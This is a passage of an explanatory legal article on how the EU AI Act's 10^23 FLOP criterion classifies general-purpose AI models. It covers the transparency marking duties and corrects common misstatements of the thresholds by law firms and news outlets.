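A dedicated translation model is like the transcription model in that its input largely determines its output. Covering 200 languages makes it more useful but arguably does not add a new kind of task. A simple way to check whether a model is dedicated to translation is to give it an instruction such as "summarise this article". A dedicated model translates the instruction. A model that writes a good summary is probably a general language model that its provider sells as a translator.

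Speech models are harder to classify because developers now often attach an audio component to an existing language model. NVIDIA, for example, built Canary-Qwen-2.5B on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B (3.7 × 10^23 FLOP), which is probably Model E in the Commission's annex. According to NVIDIA's model card, in one mode Canary-Qwen-2.5B only transcribes speech and has none of the language model's skills, such as reasoning. In the other mode, it keeps all of those skills and can summarise the transcript or answer questions about it.

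The model looks general-purpose if Qwen3-1.7B is, even though its transcription mode looks narrow by itself, because the definition depends on what the whole model can do and users can switch modes. Under the one-third rule for modifications, NVIDIA would be the provider only if it used more than about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP of its own. Otherwise, the model duties stay with Alibaba.

Robot-control models raise a similar problem. A model that receives camera images and produces only motor commands fails the output condition, even if the robot can fold laundry, cook and stack shelves. The model could still be general-purpose under paragraph 20, because those are distinct tasks. Burden and colleagues would probably not classify it that way, since they left physical interaction out of their four core domains. However, they expect robotics to make motor commands a more important kind of output.

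Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics on its general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 and added physical actions as a new kind of output. If such a model can still converse, it meets the output condition and is very likely general-purpose. A manufacturer might respond by locking the model to one type of robot, which could be done with the cryptographic checks that Burden and colleagues mention. The definition also requires that a model can be integrated into "a variety of downstream systems", and an effective lock would support the argument that this model cannot be. A contract term that forbids other uses would be much weaker evidence.

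### Rules that still apply to narrow models' products

A model outside Chapter V can still be part of a heavily regulated product. The Act's rules for AI systems depend mainly on what a system does and how people use it, so most of them apply regardless of training compute.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, so an office cannot legally use even a small, narrow model to infer employees' moods from their voices. The newest ban, which applies from December 2026, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and controlling safety functions in robot-assisted surgery. Many systems for these purposes use narrow models, and their providers will have to meet the high-risk requirements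 once the postponed rules apply.

Most of the models in the Commission's examples generate content, so the marking duty in Article 50(2) is more immediately relevant to them. Since August 2026, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text have had to add machine-readable marks and make the content detectable as artificial. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) confirmed that this can include systems with "a narrow intended purpose". Applied to the examples, those guidelines give mixed results:

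- **Speech, music and sound effects:** these are all synthetic audio, so the duty generally applies. The Commission specifically mentions realistic speech in a particular person's voice.
- **Transcription:** the duty does not apply, because a transcript does not change the meaning of what people said.
- **Upscaling:** rescaling a video clip and sharpening an image are exempt as minor edits.
- **Inpainting:** removing dust spots or completing the edge of an image is exempt. Inserting or removing a person in a way that changes the meaning is not.
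- **Chess:** a list of moves probably falls under the exclusion for short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters.

The May draft covered single-purpose tools, including a translation engine, according to an article by Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird, published by Conventus Law (2026). But in the final version, the Commission listed AI-generated translations among the edits exempt from the marking duty. It also excluded source code from that duty, although it counts code as text under the 10^23 FLOP criterion.

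According to Belitz, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, open-source systems are not exempt, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The underlying model also affects who enforces these rules. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the transparency rules and prohibitions for systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. A company that sells a voice generator based on its own narrow model will therefore usually deal with a national authority, but it would deal with the AI Office if it based the same product on its own general-purpose model.

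## Which common statements about the threshold are wrong?

Most wrong statements about the 10^23 FLOP threshold are shortened versions of the guidelines. The European Commission wrote some of the shortest ones, and news sites and law firms copied them or shortened them further. Many writers correct the error a few lines later, so readers are most likely to be misled when someone quotes a single sentence.

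### "Every model above 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose"

The European Commission published a short summary, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the same day as the guidelines. It states that a model "is considered to be a general-purpose AI model" if it meets the compute and output conditions, and it mentions no exceptions. Two weeks later, a Commission notice used stronger wording, stating that general-purpose models "are defined as" those that took over 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* and EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025) contain the same text.

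The actual definition is in Article 3(63), and a model that meets the criterion still falls outside that definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The European Commission says on its longer question-and-answer page that the criterion is "not an absolute rule". A company that reads only the short summary might prepare technical documentation and a copyright policy for a transcription model that needs neither.

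The August notice also omits text-to-image and text-to-video models, so the provider of a large image generator could wrongly conclude that the duties do not apply.

A short summary can avoid misleading readers by including the exceptions. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, says that training compute "must be greater" than the figure, but then calls the criterion "only indicative" and gives the exceptions in both directions. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), on the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses the phrase "defined as any model" in one bullet point and excludes specialised models in the next.

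### "Every model below 10^23 FLOP is exempt"

A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* implies otherwise, because it says the guidelines "define" general-purpose models as those above the threshold with the listed outputs. EUbusiness has the identical sentence, so both probably copied a Commission announcement.

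This is probably the most expensive mistake on the list, because a provider that makes it does nothing to comply. The Commission can now fine such a provider, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have checked the criteria already. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream firms, so a customer that cannot get documentation from its supplier can report the problem.

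The law firm DLA Piper errs in the other direction, writing that anyone who distils or quantises a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take the original model's compute into account, so that the smaller versions remain general-purpose. For distillation, this conflicts with the Commission's annex, which leaves out the parent model's training compute. The rule works better for quantisation, which stores the same parameters less precisely. The Commission treats a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model. A small distilled model may still be general-purpose, but because of its capabilities rather than its parent's compute.

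### "Compute alone decides", or "any audio or image will do"

Sayssa (2025), in *Training compute*, a glossary entry for the compliance-software company Dastra, writes that a model above 10^23 FLOP "is presumed to be a General-purpose AI model", but omits the criterion's condition on outputs. Without that condition, the DNA model Evo 2 and any chess engine trained with that much compute would be presumed general-purpose.

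Other summaries mention outputs but make the list too broad. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists "language/images/audio", and CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists "text, audio, image, or video outputs". Both omit the limits in paragraph 17, which covers audio only when it is language, and images or video only when they are generated from text prompts. The provider of a model that composes instrumental music could therefore waste effort proving that its model is narrow when the criterion doesn't cover it at all. The omission is partly excusable for images, because the Commission treated any image output as sufficient in its upscaling example, but not for audio.

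The European Commission's help desk for the Act also omits the output condition at one point, describing a general-purpose model in brackets as one "trained with more than 10^23 floating point operations of cumulative compute". The word "cumulative" is a second mistake. For this threshold, the annex counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. If a developer uses 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP for training and another 0.3 × 10^23 to generate private synthetic text, the model is above the threshold under the help desk's description but below it under the annex. The full criterion and the phrase "not an absolute rule" appear a few answers earlier on the same page.

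### "Transcription models fail the criterion"

A large transcription model meets the criterion because it generates text, and is excluded only because it fails the separate generality test. DLA Piper obscures this by listing the ability to perform a wide range of tasks as a third condition of the criterion, alongside compute and output. Under that version, a transcription model would fail the criterion itself. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu groups transcription models with weather forecasting and gaming models, although the latter two already fail the output condition.

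Both reach the right result for a pure transcription model, but the reason affects what its provider should do. If the model failed the criterion, the provider could cite the Commission's own indicator as evidence that the model is not general-purpose. Since the model meets it, the indicator suggests that the model is general-purpose, and the provider should keep test results showing that it is narrow.

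The business news site PYMNTS correctly explains in *European Commission Provides Guidelines for Complying With AI Act* (2025) that models for transcribing or generating speech do not count as general-purpose because they are "insufficiently general in their applications".

### "10^23 FLOP marks systemic risk"

BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) applies an explanation of the 10^23 FLOP criterion to the systemic-risk threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher. It gives both figures correctly, the higher one second, but then says that "this threshold" is roughly the compute developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model with plenty of data. Training a model of that size takes about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP and about 1,700 trillion to reach 10^25.

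A small company that confuses the 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP thresholds may think it has to notify the Commission within two weeks, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The help desk says that providers below 10^25 FLOP are not expected to do this unless the Commission has designated their model as having systemic risk. It is worse to know only the higher threshold, because the provider of a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then never write the copyright policy or training summary that the Act requires.

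### "The figure is in the Act", or "the guidelines are binding"

The 10^23 figure is not in the Act. People expect to find it there, probably because the Act contains the 10^25 figure. Writers encourage the mistake when they use phrases such as "are defined as" without saying who set the definition.

The guidelines do not bind providers, as BCLP, CADE and Freshfields all point out, but Mayer Brown writes that providers of older models "must also comply" by August 2027 with the Act "(and the GPAI Guidelines)". A provider that believes the guidelines are binding might give up a good argument that its model is outside Article 3(63). The European Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown gives two other dates for them, 28 April and 18 July 2026. A reader could therefore think the criterion is about a year newer than it is, although the firm adds that the duties were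 already in force.

DLA Piper correctly calls the guidelines non-binding but says they give insight into how "national regulators" will probably enforce the rules. National regulators cannot enforce Chapter V, so a provider that asks one how its model is classified is asking the wrong authority.

### "The figure is 10^22 and creates a rebuttable presumption"

The AI Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP in April 2025, and law firms' accurate articles about the proposal are still online. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* (2025) describes a "rebuttable presumption" above 10^22 FLOP, but it labels the proposal a draft and notes that the presumption "is not mentioned in the AI Act itself". Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* also makes clear that the figures are proposals. However, a reader who arrives from a search engine and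 skips the introduction can easily mistake the old figure for the current one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) sets the April and July versions side by side, which makes it useful for checking.

The old figure matters most to companies that fine-tune other firms' models. In April, the AI Office proposed treating these companies as providers if they used more than a third of 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 100 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is above the April threshold but only a fiftieth of the July threshold for that model.

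Some sources still use the draft's word "presumption" for the final criterion. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* gives the correct figure of 10^23 but describes the final conditions as acting together as "a rebuttable presumption". The Commission is partly responsible for this error, because paragraph 64 of its guidelines, on modified models, refers to the "threshold for a model being presumed to be a general-purpose AI model", and the help desk repeats the phrase. The wording may be left over from the April draft.

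In paragraph 17, the Commission sets out the criterion and calls it indicative, so that paragraph is a better guide than a passing phrase in a rule about something else. The Commission places the burden of producing evidence on the provider only when discussing the systemic-risk presumption. A provider that thinks 10^23 FLOP creates a presumption may therefore accept a burden of proof it does not have.

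### "Open-source models are not general-purpose"

The licence has no effect on whether a model is general-purpose. If the model doesn't have systemic risk, a qualifying open-source licence frees the provider from three duties:

- keeping technical documentation for the authorities
- giving documentation to downstream firms
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

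The copyright policy and the public training summary remain compulsory. The Commission's reason is that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

DLA Piper writes that general-purpose models "may be exempt" if they meet the open-source conditions, but doesn't say what they are exempt from. A research group that relies on this might release its weights without publishing a training summary, and so breach the Act. Mayer Brown is more precise in about the same space, saying that "certain obligations around transparency" do not apply.

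Many models that people call open-source don't qualify for the open-source exemption. A licence disqualifies a model if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model, for example by offering it only on its own website with paid advertisements.

DLA Piper and BCLP overstate this last condition when they give paid support as an example of monetisation without qualification. Paid support counts against the provider if users must buy it to access the model or if the model does not work without it. Freshfields notes that optional paid services are acceptable. DLA Piper also treats usage limits in general as disqualifying, but the Commission accepts proportionate limits on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental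 rights.

### Operations per second, and the missing superscript

The threshold is a total number of floating-point operations, so training on a slow computer can reach it if it runs for long enough. PYMNTS wrongly expands FLOP as "floating-point operations per second", which is a rate. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, while FLOPs is the plural of FLOP. Pinsent Masons' description of FLOP as "a measure of computing power" also blurs the distinction between a total and a rate.

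PYMNTS also gives 10^24 as the figure in the definition. It took this from the Commission's example of a model in scope, which is at ten times the threshold. At the peak speed the Commission assumed for an A100 chip, 10^24 operations per second would require more than three billion chips, so a developer who believed the article would conclude that the rules apply to no one.

Other texts give a number that is far too small. The July articles by EU Reporter and EUbusiness contain the phrase "1023floating point operations", and Mayer Brown has "1023 FLOPs". The correct number, 10^23, is about 10^20 times larger. Multiplying two ten-by-ten matrices takes 1,900 operations, so training virtually every AI model would exceed a threshold of 1,023.

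The figure "1023 FLOP" is probably a copying error. In the guidelines, the 23 is a superscript, and pasting the sentence into plain text removes that formatting. Some web pages may display the number correctly and lose the superscript only when the text is copied. EU Reporter's August article uses a caret, "10^23", which survives copying.

When 10^23 loses its superscript and becomes "1023", few lawyers will take it to mean 1,023 operations, but the thresholds will look closer together than they are. The Commission's tenfold increase from 10^22 to 10^23 looks like a minor correction when it is written as "1022" to "1023", and "1025" looks almost the same as "1023" although 10^25 is a hundred times larger. A company that copies these numbers into a compliance checklist should write them with a caret or in words.

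### Questions for a provisional classification

The Commission expects providers to estimate, before a large pre-training run, whether the model will exceed 10^23 FLOP. A developer can therefore go through these questions when planning the model and again when testing the finished version.

1. Will the model reach the EU market? Free downloads, API access, release inside an app and some internal uses all count. If the answer is no, the provider duties do not apply.
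2. Is the developer the provider? A company that modifies another firm's model should apply the one-third rule first. An employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not the provider.
3. Did the compute that directly contributed to parameter updates exceed 10^23 FLOP?
4. Can the model generate language, or generate images or video from text? If the answers to this question and the previous one are both yes, the model is probably general-purpose. If either is no, it probably is not.
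5. Can the model competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks? The developer should test this whatever the earlier answers were, because this answer overrides them. It should keep the results, especially if they contradict the criterion.
6. If the model is general-purpose, does its cumulative training compute exceed 10^25 FLOP, or has the Commission designated it as having systemic risk? If either is true, the heavier duties apply. A provider that expects to cross the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this.
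7. If the model is general-purpose without systemic risk, do its licence, its business model and the published information about it meet the open-source conditions? If so, the provider still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. If not, it has the full set of ordinary duties.
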